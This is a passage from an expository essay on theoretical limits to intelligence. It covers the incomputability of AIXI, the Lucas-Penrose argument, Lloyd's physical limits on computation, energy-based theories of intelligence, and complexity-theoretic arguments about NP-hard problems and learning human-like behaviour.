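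In practice, these limits on program length constrain a forecaster less than computing time does. Legg shows that one short forecaster learns every sequence for which some program can write the first $n$ bits in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large enough $n$. For the first hundred bits, that allows about $10^{30}$ steps, so the sequences this forecaster misses are practically impossible to compute. But the forecaster is too slow to use, and Legg notes that his argument also applies to computing time. If a forecaster takes a second over each guess, a sequence that defeats it can be generated in barely more than a second per bit.

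### Forecasters whose power nobody can prove

Suppose some axioms and rules of proof never lead to a false conclusion. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, looking for one that shows that a particular forecaster learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. When it found one, it would print that forecaster and stop.

This search program is short. It needs a description of the axioms and rules, and the number $n$, which takes about 30 bits even if $n$ is a million. But any forecaster it prints must have complexity of about $n$, and a short program cannot print something whose shortest program is long. Once $n$ is large enough, the search never succeeds, so no such proof exists. Legg puts the cut-off at around 1,000 bits for reasonable axioms.

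He concludes that mathematics cannot be used to discover extremely powerful learning algorithms. This is true only of forecasters that learn every sequence up to the given complexity, including sequences that are practically impossible to compute. His own result about the short forecaster is an ordinary proof that a known algorithm learns an enormous class of sequences.

### Why no program computes AIXI

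AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but no program can compute its actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this by supposing that one could. Another program could then run an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and full reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment, say a millionth to this one. After earning nothing for long enough, AIXI would expect less than a millionth of the full reward from continuing as before. Deviating would then have the higher expected reward, so AIXI would deviate. This is a contradiction, because AIXI cannot act differently from itself, so no such program can exist.

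AIXI avoids this trap because no computable environment can predict AIXI's next action. For the same reason, the worlds AIXI considers include none that contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues count this among the theory's shortcomings.

A program can still approach some incomputable answers by guessing and revising. For example, to find out whether another program ever finishes, it can run that program, answer "no" at first, and switch to "yes" if the program stops. The answer is eventually right, but nobody can be sure that a "no" is final. Anything a program can approach in this way is *limit computable*. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

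Leike and Hutter find two obstacles for AIXI. The first is that when two actions have exactly the same expected reward, an agent may never settle on one, however much its estimates improve. It can avoid this by accepting any action whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best. The second is that AIXI's original definition counts only rewards in histories that go on forever, although an environment's program may stall. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and another earns 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without further rewards. An agent that follows the original definition chooses the action that earns 0.01. Leike and Hutter change the definition so that every reward counts.

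With both changes, a program can approximate AIXI's behaviour to within any chosen margin, but nobody can tell how long it must run before its choice is good enough. Similarly, a table of AIXI's first thousand actions exists, but there is no general method for filling it in and knowing that it is right.

### What a computable version costs

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI. It considers only programs of up to $l$ bits that take at most time $t$ per action. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. A useless program could give an enormous estimate, so AIXItl uses only programs that provably never overestimate. Before it starts acting, it finds these programs by generating every string of symbols of a set length and checking which ones are valid proofs. At every step, it runs all the programs it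 found and takes the action with the highest estimate.

There are about $2^l$ programs to run, so each action takes time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. If each program gets a millisecond and a computer runs them one after another, the times are roughly as follows:

| Maximum program length | Number of programs | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 17 minutes |
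| 30 bits | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
| 60 bits | 1.2 billion billion | 37 million years |

A 60-bit program is very short, and a computer twice as fast can handle programs only one bit longer in the same time. Searching for proofs takes even longer. A search for 100-bit proofs, which are too short to prove anything interesting, takes about $10^{34}$ steps, or 400 million years at a billion billion steps a second.

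In return, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. But it ignores a program that acts very well if no short proof shows that the program's estimates are safe. The programs also have to take over from one another mid-plan, which Hutter compares to continuing another player's game of chess. AIXItl takes far longer than $t$ to choose each action, so it is not the best agent that works within time $t$. Hutter allows that there may be no such agent.

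### The Lucas-Penrose argument

All these limits apply to programs. Whether they apply to people depends on whether human thought is a kind of computation, which the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose deny. Their argument relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof that a program can apply, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove that sentence, it would also prove a contradiction. A consistent system therefore can't prove the sentence, which makes the sentence true.

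In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) considers a machine that produces truths of arithmetic from a fixed stock of assumptions and operations. Its output therefore corresponds to the theorems of some formal system. The machine cannot produce that system's Gödel sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. Lucas concludes that the person is not that machine. An engineer could add the sentence to the machine's assumptions, or add a rule that supplies such sentences endlessly, but the result would be a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

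Turing had already objected that outdoing one machine is a petty triumph, since another machine might answer correctly. Lucas replies that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must be able to specify one machine that does everything a mind can do, and that he can show that any machine they specify fails to do so. He says he isn't claiming that minds are superior.

The standard reply is that Gödel proved only that the system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas admits that "there is no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency. He argues that people can still reasonably regard themselves as consistent, because they correct contradictions when they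 notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. He adds that people have to assume their own consistency in order to think, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out that they might still be inconsistent. A contradiction can also go unnoticed, as in Lucas's own example of naive set theory, which seemed to be common sense until mathematicians found that it was inconsistent.

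*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarizes the argument, beginning with the claim that insightful people can intuit the consistency of many formal systems and ending with the claim that they can do so for almost any. The argument needs the stronger claim because it has to cover the system that would match the person's own mind. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected that such a system might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel sentence. People could then be machines without being able to tell which machines they are.

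Penrose's 1994 version is meant to work without inspecting a machine. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows her reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so she concludes that F is sound, and that it remains sound when the assumption that she is F is added to it. She can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system is also supposed to capture her reasoning, and it cannot prove that sentence. Penrose concludes that there is no such F.

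The philosopher David Chalmers thinks the weakest step is the claim that the mathematician knows she is sound. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, gives an example of a flawed proof that mathematicians accepted. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that his argument concerns only what they regard as unassailably true. McDermott finds that category too vague. Even if it were precise, a mathematician's belief that she had never put a false statement in it would be an assumption, and the argument requires her to know it.

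### Whether the theorems separate people from machines

People face limits of the same form. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, but other people can see that it is true. This doesn't show that they have a kind of mind Lucas lacks.

The diagonal argument doesn't settle the question either. If a person's guesses are computable, or computable apart from some randomness, then some computable sequence defeats that person as it would a machine. If they are not computable, the argument doesn't apply, but whether they are computable is the point in dispute. A person's behaviour can't settle this, because everyone says only finitely many things in a lifetime, and a program could store them all in a table. Lucas replies that what matters is what a person could do, not what they actually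 do, but nobody can observe everything a person could do. Gödel himself concluded in 1951 only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve.

Machines may also be less restricted than Lucas supposed. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that Gödel's formula for consistency is stronger than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended. Lucas could still point to the Gödel sentence, which remains unprovable, and a proof within arithmetic would not reassure somebody who doubted arithmetic. But if the argument is right, machines as well as people can verify their own consistency in the sense that matters.

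Incompleteness has not kept machines from doing advanced mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-generated proofs about the equations of fluid flow and the limits of quantum speed-ups. Lucas could accept these proofs, since he expected machines to surpass people in many respects. He also allowed that engineers might build something complicated enough to answer its own Gödel question correctly, but he would call it a mind and not "a machine within the meaning of the act". So if his argument succeeded, minds would do something other than compute, but people might still be able to build one.

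## Physical limits on computation

AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, can take millions of years to choose one action. A faster computer would need less time, but physics limits how fast a computer can run, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates these limits for the "ultimate laptop", a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre.

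### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

$$E_{\text{erase}} \ge k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $T$ is the temperature in kelvins and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about $2.87 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule can erase at most about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

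The basic laws of physics never turn two different states of a closed system into the same state. Resetting a memory cell to 0 leaves the cell in the same state whatever it held before, so the information about its old value must end up outside the cell. It goes into the random motion of the surrounding molecules, which is heat.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In the 1950s John von Neumann mistakenly speculated that every logical operation releases this much heat. The operation NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can be recovered from the output, and no heat has to escape. AND gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so it loses information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible operations. In theory, there is no limit to how many operations a computer can perform per joule of heat. In practice,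 computers make errors and have to erase them, which releases heat. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) add in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* that the heat from a reversible operation approaches zero only as the operation takes longer.

### The limit on speed

Energy also limits speed, even in a machine that wastes none of it. To flip a bit, a physical system has to move from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy $E$ needs at least this long to do so:

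$$\Delta t \ge \frac{\pi \hbar}{2E}$$

The constant $\hbar$ is about $1.05 \times 10^{-34}$ joule-seconds, so one joule allows at most about $6 \times 10^{33}$ operations a second. Spreading the joule over a thousand components doesn't raise the total, because each component then has a thousandth of the energy and runs at a thousandth of the speed. An operation needs the energy but doesn't use it up, and a component can return it to a battery afterwards.

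Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, usually given as $mc^2/h$ for a computer of mass $m$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $h = 2\pi\hbar$. This is about $1.36 \times 10^{50}$ bits a second for each kilogram. Lloyd reports that critics faulted Bremermann's reasoning, partly because he misinterpreted Heisenberg's uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin limit is exactly four times as high for the same mass, so the criticism makes little difference to the number.

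### The limits on memory and communication

A system with $N$ distinguishable states can store $\log_2 N$ bits. Eight light switches have 256 possible settings, for example, so they store 8 bits. Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how many bits $I$ fit into a sphere of radius $R$ that contains a total energy $E$:

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the Bekenstein bound is about $1.6 \times 10^{42}$ bits. Black holes reach the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole is so small that it would hold only about $4 \times 10^{16}$ bits. Lloyd therefore estimates the laptop's memory by imagining all its mass turned into radiation and counting the states the radiation could be in, which gives $2.13 \times 10^{31}$ bits. The mix of particles has little effect on this estimate, since 10,000 times as many types of particle would make the memory only ten times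 as large.

No signal travels faster than light, which takes about a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres. In that time, each bit of the ultimate laptop could flip roughly ten billion times. Distant parts of the machine therefore have to work on separate pieces of a problem, because a result from one side reaches the other billions of steps later. A larger machine can store more information, but signals take longer to cross it. Light takes about 42 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, long enough for an ordinary processor running at a billion steps a second to complete 42 million steps.

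### The ultimate laptop, the universe and the brain

One kilogram of matter contains about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, according to Einstein's formula $E = mc^2$. If all of that energy went into computing, the ultimate laptop could perform about $5.4 \times 10^{50}$ operations a second. Nobody knows how to control such a machine, because its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion at more than 500 million kelvins. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require about $4 \times 10^{26}$ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

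Lloyd also considers a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It would hold about $10^{25}$ bits and perform about $10^{40}$ operations a second. This is a more plausible target, though still far beyond existing technology.

Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same limits to all the matter from which light has had time to reach us. That matter could perform about $10^{102}$ operations a second, and so could have performed about $10^{120}$ since the big bang. It could store about $10^{90}$ bits, or $10^{120}$ if gravity can store information too. By Lloyd's generous estimate, all the computers people had built by 2001 had performed about $2 \times 10^{31}$ operations. The limit on total operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so $10^{120}$ is the limit only to date.

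These limits are a serious obstacle for AIXItl, because an agent that works through every possible program gains very little from even an enormous computer. If AIXItl needed a million operations to run each program, the ultimate laptop could run all programs of up to about 148 bits in one second. All the matter in the observable universe, computing since the big bang to choose a single action, could have run all programs of up to about 378 bits.

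The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which could erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second at body temperature. How many operations it performs depends on what counts as an operation. A rough count assumes about $10^{14}$ connections between neurons and one signal a second through each, which gives $10^{14}$ signals a second. Some researchers would count many operations for each signal, because neurons also do some processing of their own.

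A kilogram of ordinary matter at Lloyd's limit would be more than a billion billion times as fast as a brain that performed $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second. But if it erased a bit in every operation at room temperature, it would give off about $3 \times 10^{19}$ watts, more than a hundred times the power that the Earth receives from the Sun, so it would have to be almost perfectly reversible. A machine that erased a bit in every operation and ran on 20 watts could perform at most $7 \times 10^{21}$ operations a second, which is still 70 million times the rough count of the brain's signals per second. On either comparison, physical limits allow far more computation than a brain appears to do.

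### Listing every chess position

A chess position is legal if legal moves can lead to it from the start of the game. John Tromp, in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, describes how he and other programmers estimated the total by drawing 2 million random positions and, for each one, either finding a game that leads to it or proving that there is none. *On the number of chess positions* combines two samples and gives a total of $4.822 \times 10^{44}$, with a margin of about 0.6%.

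If finding and checking each position took a million operations, the ultimate laptop would list them all in about 0.9 seconds.

But the list would not fit in its memory. In *John's Chess Playground*, Tromp gives an upper bound of about $7.7 \times 10^{45}$ positions, so 153 bits are enough to give each one its own number. Listing all the legal positions this way would take about $7 \times 10^{46}$ bits, which would fill more than 3 million billion ultimate laptops. Even one bit per legal position, to record whether White can force a win, would fill about 20 trillion of them and exceed the Bekenstein bound for a one-kilogram, one-litre machine by a factor of 300.

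A program can list all possible chess positions with very little memory if it shows them one at a time and overwrites each with the next. The list has a low Kolmogorov complexity, because the rules of chess and a method for going through the positions are enough to generate it. Playing well doesn't require storing the list either, since chess programs beat the best human players without it. The limit on memory rules out playing from a stored table of every position, but it doesn't show how good a player can be.

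### Why finite agents have a maximum

In the mailing-list post *Limiting factor to the Intelligence Singularity?*, Resch (2023) argues that Lloyd's limits imply a limit on intelligence, because intelligence depends on computation and memory. That dependence could take many forms, so the argument needs another step, which counting the possible agents provides.

An agent with limited energy in a limited space has a finite number of distinguishable internal states, $N$. Its sensors and limbs are also finite, so it can receive only some number $O$ of different observations at each step and choose between some number $A$ of actions. To specify the agent completely, one has to say which state it starts in, which action it takes in each state, and which state it enters next after each observation. The number of ways to do this is

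$$N \times A^N \times N^{N O}$$

With two states, two actions and two observations, there are $2 \times 4 \times 16 = 128$ possible agents, and many of them behave identically. The number for the ultimate laptop is vastly larger, since $N$ alone has about $6 \times 10^{30}$ digits, but it is still finite. If a measure gives each agent a score, at least one agent must therefore have the highest score.

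An infinite set of agents may have no best member. For example, if agents look up AIXI's actions in a table, an agent with a longer table can always do better. If the table has to fit into a litre, its length is limited, so there is a best agent. Even in Bill Hibbard's endless hierarchy, any finite set of agents includes one that gets at least as far up as the others.

Agents that act at random complicate the argument. They can choose an action with any probability between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many such agents even if each has only two internal states. A best agent still exists if the measure is an expected reward in which the distant future counts for almost nothing. This is because small changes in the probabilities then change the score only slightly, and such a score always reaches its maximum when the range of probabilities includes its endpoints.

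The argument also needs a measure that ranks all agents in a single order. If some pairs can't be compared, as with the sprinter and the swimmer, some agents will be unsurpassed, but there may be no best agent overall. The argument needs a limit on resources too. An agent can gain memory by taking over more matter, as a person does by using a notebook, but that matter then counts as part of the agent. If matter and space were endless, each agent would still be finite, but there might always be a better one. With any fixed supply, the intelligence of every physical agent is bounded.

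### Where the maximum lies

The counting argument proves that a maximum exists but does not show how high it is. An agent with a few kilobytes of memory can play noughts and crosses perfectly, as many children can, and a larger agent can do no better. Other tasks may leave room for improvement at any scale that physics allows. We can calculate from the physical limits how many operations an agent can perform, but not the score it can achieve with them.

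Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of fundamental limit that apply even to a system far more capable than people:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of signals (light), the energy needed to erase information (Landauer), the speed of computation (Bremermann) and the information that fits into a finite space (Bekenstein) |
| Real time | Experiments that no simulation can replace, such as those on organisms, economies and the weather |
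| Manipulating matter | Which arrangements of matter are possible with finite space and energy, and how quickly anyone can build them |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control when knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise |
| Complexity theory | Problems that a computer can solve in principle but not in a practical amount of time |
| Logic | Questions that no program can answer, such as the general halting problem |

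Besides curing ageing, they name simulating a whole human brain and restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity as feats whose feasibility these limits do not easily settle. For example, by Lloyd's figures, a kilogram of matter could perform far more operations than the rough count of the brain's signals, so the speed limit doesn't rule out simulating a brain. But a simulation also requires measuring a real brain in enough detail, and the speed limit has no bearing on whether anyone can do that.

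Genewein and colleagues expect the level of intelligence that machines reach to depend on diminishing returns, or on hard limits to how far people can scale up computing. They think this level won't be near the human one. The comparison with the brain partly supports this view, because the physical limit on computation is far above what the brain performs. But the comparison doesn't show how much intelligence the extra computation would add.

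### Theories that link intelligence to energy

Researchers have recently proposed theories that connect intelligence directly to energy. A successful one could show how intelligent a system can be with a given power supply.

In *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) divides a system's power consumption by its weighted score on a fixed set of tasks. He assumes that the score is at most a constant $\alpha$ times the number of irreversible operations the system performs. Each of these operations dissipates at least the energy set by Landauer's limit, so any given score requires a minimum amount of power.

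The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that one value of $\alpha$ holds for every possible machine, which nobody has shown. Bennett's result means that a redesigned computer could give the same answers, and so get the same score, with far fewer irreversible operations. Perrier argues that planning is irreversible because it involves merging possible futures and overwriting memories, but admits that it is unclear how generally the link holds. However, a reversible computer can undo its intermediate work instead of erasing it. An agent with a finite memory does eventually have to erase old observations, but the energy this takes depends on how much it observes, not on how cleverly it acts. *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (2026) separates the hardware that runs a system from the hardware that trains or repairs it, which makes the accounting clearer but does not settle which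 tasks and weights to use.

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed physical work an agent causes per unit of information it irreversibly processes. If two crane operators made the same decisions but one crane lifted loads ten times as heavy, its operator would score about ten times as high without thinking any better. A fully reversible agent has no finite score. Fagan states that the definition doesn't directly measure success at tasks, so it measures efficiency rather than intelligence in the usual sense.

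Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, starts from the sound premise that any physical agent has finite memory, computing power and bandwidth. Li postulates that the complexity of each change in an agent's internal model can't exceed the number of bits that its power supply could erase in the time available, and concludes that agents need language and logic to stay within this limit. But Landauer's principle limits how many bits an agent can erase with a given amount of energy, not how complex the changes in its model can be. The limit is also so loose that it hardly forces a brain to think in symbols. In a tenth of a second, a 20-watt brain could erase about $7 \times 10^{20}$ bits, or 7 million for each of its $10^{14}$ connections.

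Takahashi and Hayashi more cautiously propose a way to report efficiency, not a universal score. They measure how many bits an agent learns about its environment, and how many bits of control it has, per joule. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of control. For an agent that reuses its memory, Landauer's principle limits learning to about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits per joule at room temperature. They also prove that this limit disappears if the agent receives blank memory and the energy used to prepare it isn't counted. The agent can then copy information into the blank memory reversibly, with almost no heat.

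Their worked example compares two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger model needs about 0.46 fewer bits to encode each token (a word or part of one) of a test text, which saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took about 4.4 billion joules more, so it saves about 0.1 bits per extra joule. Testing both models on two billion tokens would double that figure without changing either model. Researchers can use the figure to compare systems on the same test, but its distance from Landauer's limit means very little.

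Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that such theories don't distinguish useful knowledge from mere order, and illustrates the difference with three simple agents. In each round, the agents see two bits, only one of which determines the right action. The first agent learns to use the relevant bit, the second memorises all four combinations, and the third remembers only the irrelevant bit. The first two are equally accurate in training. In 1,000 test environments with varying numbers of irrelevant bits, the first agent succeeds every time and the second about 54% of the time. The first is also 50% more energy-efficient than the second, but only because Djordjevic assigns it two erasures a round and the second three.

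Djordjevic also separates capability from efficiency. A trained system that has stopped learning gains no new knowledge per joule, but it may still be highly capable. He measures capability as a system's average success over a chosen range of environments. This measure excludes energy and, like the Legg-Hutter score, depends on how much weight each environment gets.

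## Hard problems and what they imply for intelligent agents

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman wants the shortest round trip that visits each city once. With $n$ cities there are $(n-1)!/2$ possible trips, since the starting point and the direction don't affect the length. Twenty cities allow about $6 \times 10^{16}$ trips, and sixty allow about $7 \times 10^{79}$. Lloyd estimates that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed about $10^{120}$ operations since the big bang, which is too few to try every trip through 82 cities.

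In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method. Suppose the salesman has visited ten particular cities, ending in Lyon. The order in which he visited the other nine doesn't affect the rest of the trip, so a computer needs to store only the shortest route through those ten cities that ends in Lyon. The method builds up such routes one city at a time, in about $n^2 2^n$ steps. The table compares it with trying every trip, and with an imaginary method that takes $n^3$ steps, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

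| Method | 20 cities | 60 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Try every trip | 2 years | $2 \times 10^{63}$ years |
| Held and Karp, $n^2 2^n$ steps | 0.4 seconds | 130,000 years |
| Imaginary method, $n^3$ steps | 8 millionths of a second | 0.2 thousandths of a second |

Three times as many cities take the imaginary method 27 times as long, and Held and Karp's method about ten trillion times as long.

A problem is in P if some program solves every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the instance's size, such as $n^3$. Sorting a list and finding the shortest route between two cities are both in P. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is easy to confirm. "Is there a round trip shorter than 3,000 kilometres?" is in NP because anyone who sees such a trip can add up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time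 method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard.

Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that no polynomial-time method for the traveling salesman problem exists, but nobody has proved that they differ. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, November 2026) still had to assume it. All these problems are computable, unlike the halting problem, and the only obstacle is time. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, meaning how the time needed to solve every instance, including the hardest, grows with the size of the instance.

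### The argument that hardness limits every reasoner

Some writers conclude from this that great intelligence would bring little advantage. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, sets out their argument and then disputes it. The argument is that most problems an intelligent agent faces, such as planning routes or proving theorems, are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve them only when they are small. The best agent therefore solves slightly larger problems than its rivals, gains slightly more from them, and makes only a slight difference in the long run. Because this is true of every agent, even many superior agents together would change little.

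Using Held and Karp's method for the travelling salesman problem, a computer a thousand times as fast as another can plan a tour of 69 cities in the time the slower one takes to plan a tour of 60. A computer a million times as fast can plan a tour of 79 in that time.

Ramez Naam argues that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could copy itself, which would produce an equally intelligent successor with almost no effort. He also points out that Naam holds the supply of computing fixed. Diminishing returns mean that each further gain in intelligence requires more computing, but an agent that can obtain more computers may still be able to achieve those gains.

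Nathan Myhrvold expects hard mathematical problems to keep people employed, and mentions chess and Go as games that computers have mastered. Gwern points out that these games are themselves computationally hard. However, the hardness theorems describe how difficulty grows with the size of the board, so they don't show how hard it is to find the best play on a board of fixed size, such as the 64 squares of ordinary chess.

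### Ways around a hard problem

Gwern first replies that worst cases are not typical. He uses the travelling salesman and another NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, as examples. 3-SAT can be pictured as a panel of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, such as "switch 1 on, or switch 4 off, or switch 9 on", and holds if at least one of them is in the position named. The task is to find out whether any setting of the panel satisfies every rule. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings, so 300 switches have about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

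Yet programs routinely solve much larger problems of this kind, including versions with longer rules. The program Lingeling solved an automated planning problem with 417,476 switches and 92.9 million rules. Another planning program found a solution with nearly 20 million switches in 14.5 seconds. Other programs have found the shortest tour of 85,900 cities, although Held and Karp's method would take more than a hundred thousand years for 60 cities. Problems from planning or engineering usually have a structure that lets a program rule out huge numbers of possibilities at once.

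This reply is convincing for problems that arise naturally, but less so for problems set by an opponent. Someone who designs a code deliberately picks instances that seem hard, so a codebreaker can't count on getting easy ones. For these problems, Gwern argues instead that agents can avoid them or change them, and quotes a remark about the weather usually attributed to John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Intelligence agencies seldom need to defeat encryption mathematically when they can intercept a computer in the post, steal the key or read the message before anyone encrypts it. Similarly, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can find its way if its owner paints lines on the floor.

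Approximation often suffices too. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, by 2007 programs had found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, which is less than half a kilometre extra on a 1,000-kilometre trip. But some problems are hard even to approximate. If every rule in a 3-SAT problem names three different switches, a random setting breaks any given rule only one time in eight, so it satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to guarantee a noticeably larger share, even when some setting satisfies them all. An agent that needs such a guarantee therefore still faces an NP-hard problem, even if it will accept an imperfect solution.

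Gwern next replies that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one works a million times as fast. An agent can also acquire more hardware, as people did when they built supercomputers. How much this helps depends on the problem. If the number of steps grows as $n^2$, a thousandfold advantage in speed allows problems about 32 times as large. For the exact tour of 60 cities, the same advantage allowed nine more cities, which supports Naam's argument.

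Gwern also compares animals by neuron count. A fly has about 250,000 neurons and a mouse 71 million, but he doubts that a mouse is 284 times as smart. Humans have about 86 billion, roughly 113 times as many as a cat, and he assumes that additional neurons brought diminishing returns throughout this range. Humans nevertheless transformed the planet. Nobody can say how quickly the returns diminished without a ratio scale for intelligence, but the example does show that a species can gain enormous power by adding neurons even if returns diminish.

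The last reply is that small advantages compound. In chess, Elo ratings predict the share of points that each player will win. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882, and the chess program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. At those ratings, Komodo would be expected to take about 94% of the points against him. If it won each game with that probability, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. In the same way, slightly better choices at each move can add up to an almost certain win. Businesses can compound an advantage by reinvesting what they earn, and a 1% annual edge on the stock market can eventually make an investor very rich.

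But compounding requires an advantage that lasts. Extra intelligence gives no advantage in noughts and crosses between two careful players, and in business rivals may copy a better method. Gwern has shown that the argument from hardness fails as a general proof, because each of its steps has important exceptions, but he hasn't shown how much a more intelligent agent would gain on any particular task. He concludes that little can be inferred from complexity classes about what people or machines can do, except that neither is omnipotent. The limits apply equally to every agent and do not place the ceiling near the human level.

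### Learning to behave like a person

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in polynomial time. They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who has an ideal learning method and can collect examples of human behaviour at will. Each example pairs a situation, described in $n$ bits, with something a person might do in it. Her method must use these examples to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that responds to new situations as people do.

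The program only has to do better than chance, by a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. Because this standard is very low, proving that meeting it is intractable would be a strong result.

The proof relies on a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed to be NP-hard in 2022. A computer receives strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. It has to distinguish two cases, one in which some short program gets every label right and one in which no program of the permitted length does noticeably better than a coin toss.

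Suppose that Ingenia's method ran in polynomial time. Anyone could give it Hirahara's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviour", then test the resulting program on fresh samples. If a short program gets every label right, a program that beats chance exists, so the method has to find one, and the test would show that it beats chance. If no program can beat chance, the test would show that the method's program doesn't. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, with a small chance of error, and so give a fast method for every problem in NP. Like most complexity theorists, van Rooij and colleagues believe that there is no such method, so they conclude that Ingenia's cannot exist either.

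The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. It allows the pairs of situations and behaviours to follow any distribution, including the ones Hirahara constructed to be hard. Human behaviour follows a much more particular distribution, which could be tractable to learn even if the hard ones are not.

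Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. It would need a definition of "human-like" precise enough to show that human behaviour includes the hard cases. It would also have to account for the learning method's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some patterns over others, because a method that does badly on arbitrary data may do well on data that suit its bias.

The objection succeeds. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no fast method learns every distribution that a short program can produce, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast methods. To reach their conclusion about people, they would also need to show that human behaviour is among the hard distributions. Learning human behaviour may still be intractable, but their theorem doesn't prove that it is.

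### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Gwern lists one more escape from hardness: a conjecture about it may simply be false. In October 2026 this happened to one of the best-known conjectures in the field. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It holds that there is a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with $n$ switches in

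$$O(2^{\varepsilon n})$$

steps. Trying every setting takes about $2^n$ steps, and the best earlier methods took roughly $1.3^n$. The hypothesis allows further progress of this kind, but only down to some limit. Beyond it, a fixed number of extra switches would always double the time.

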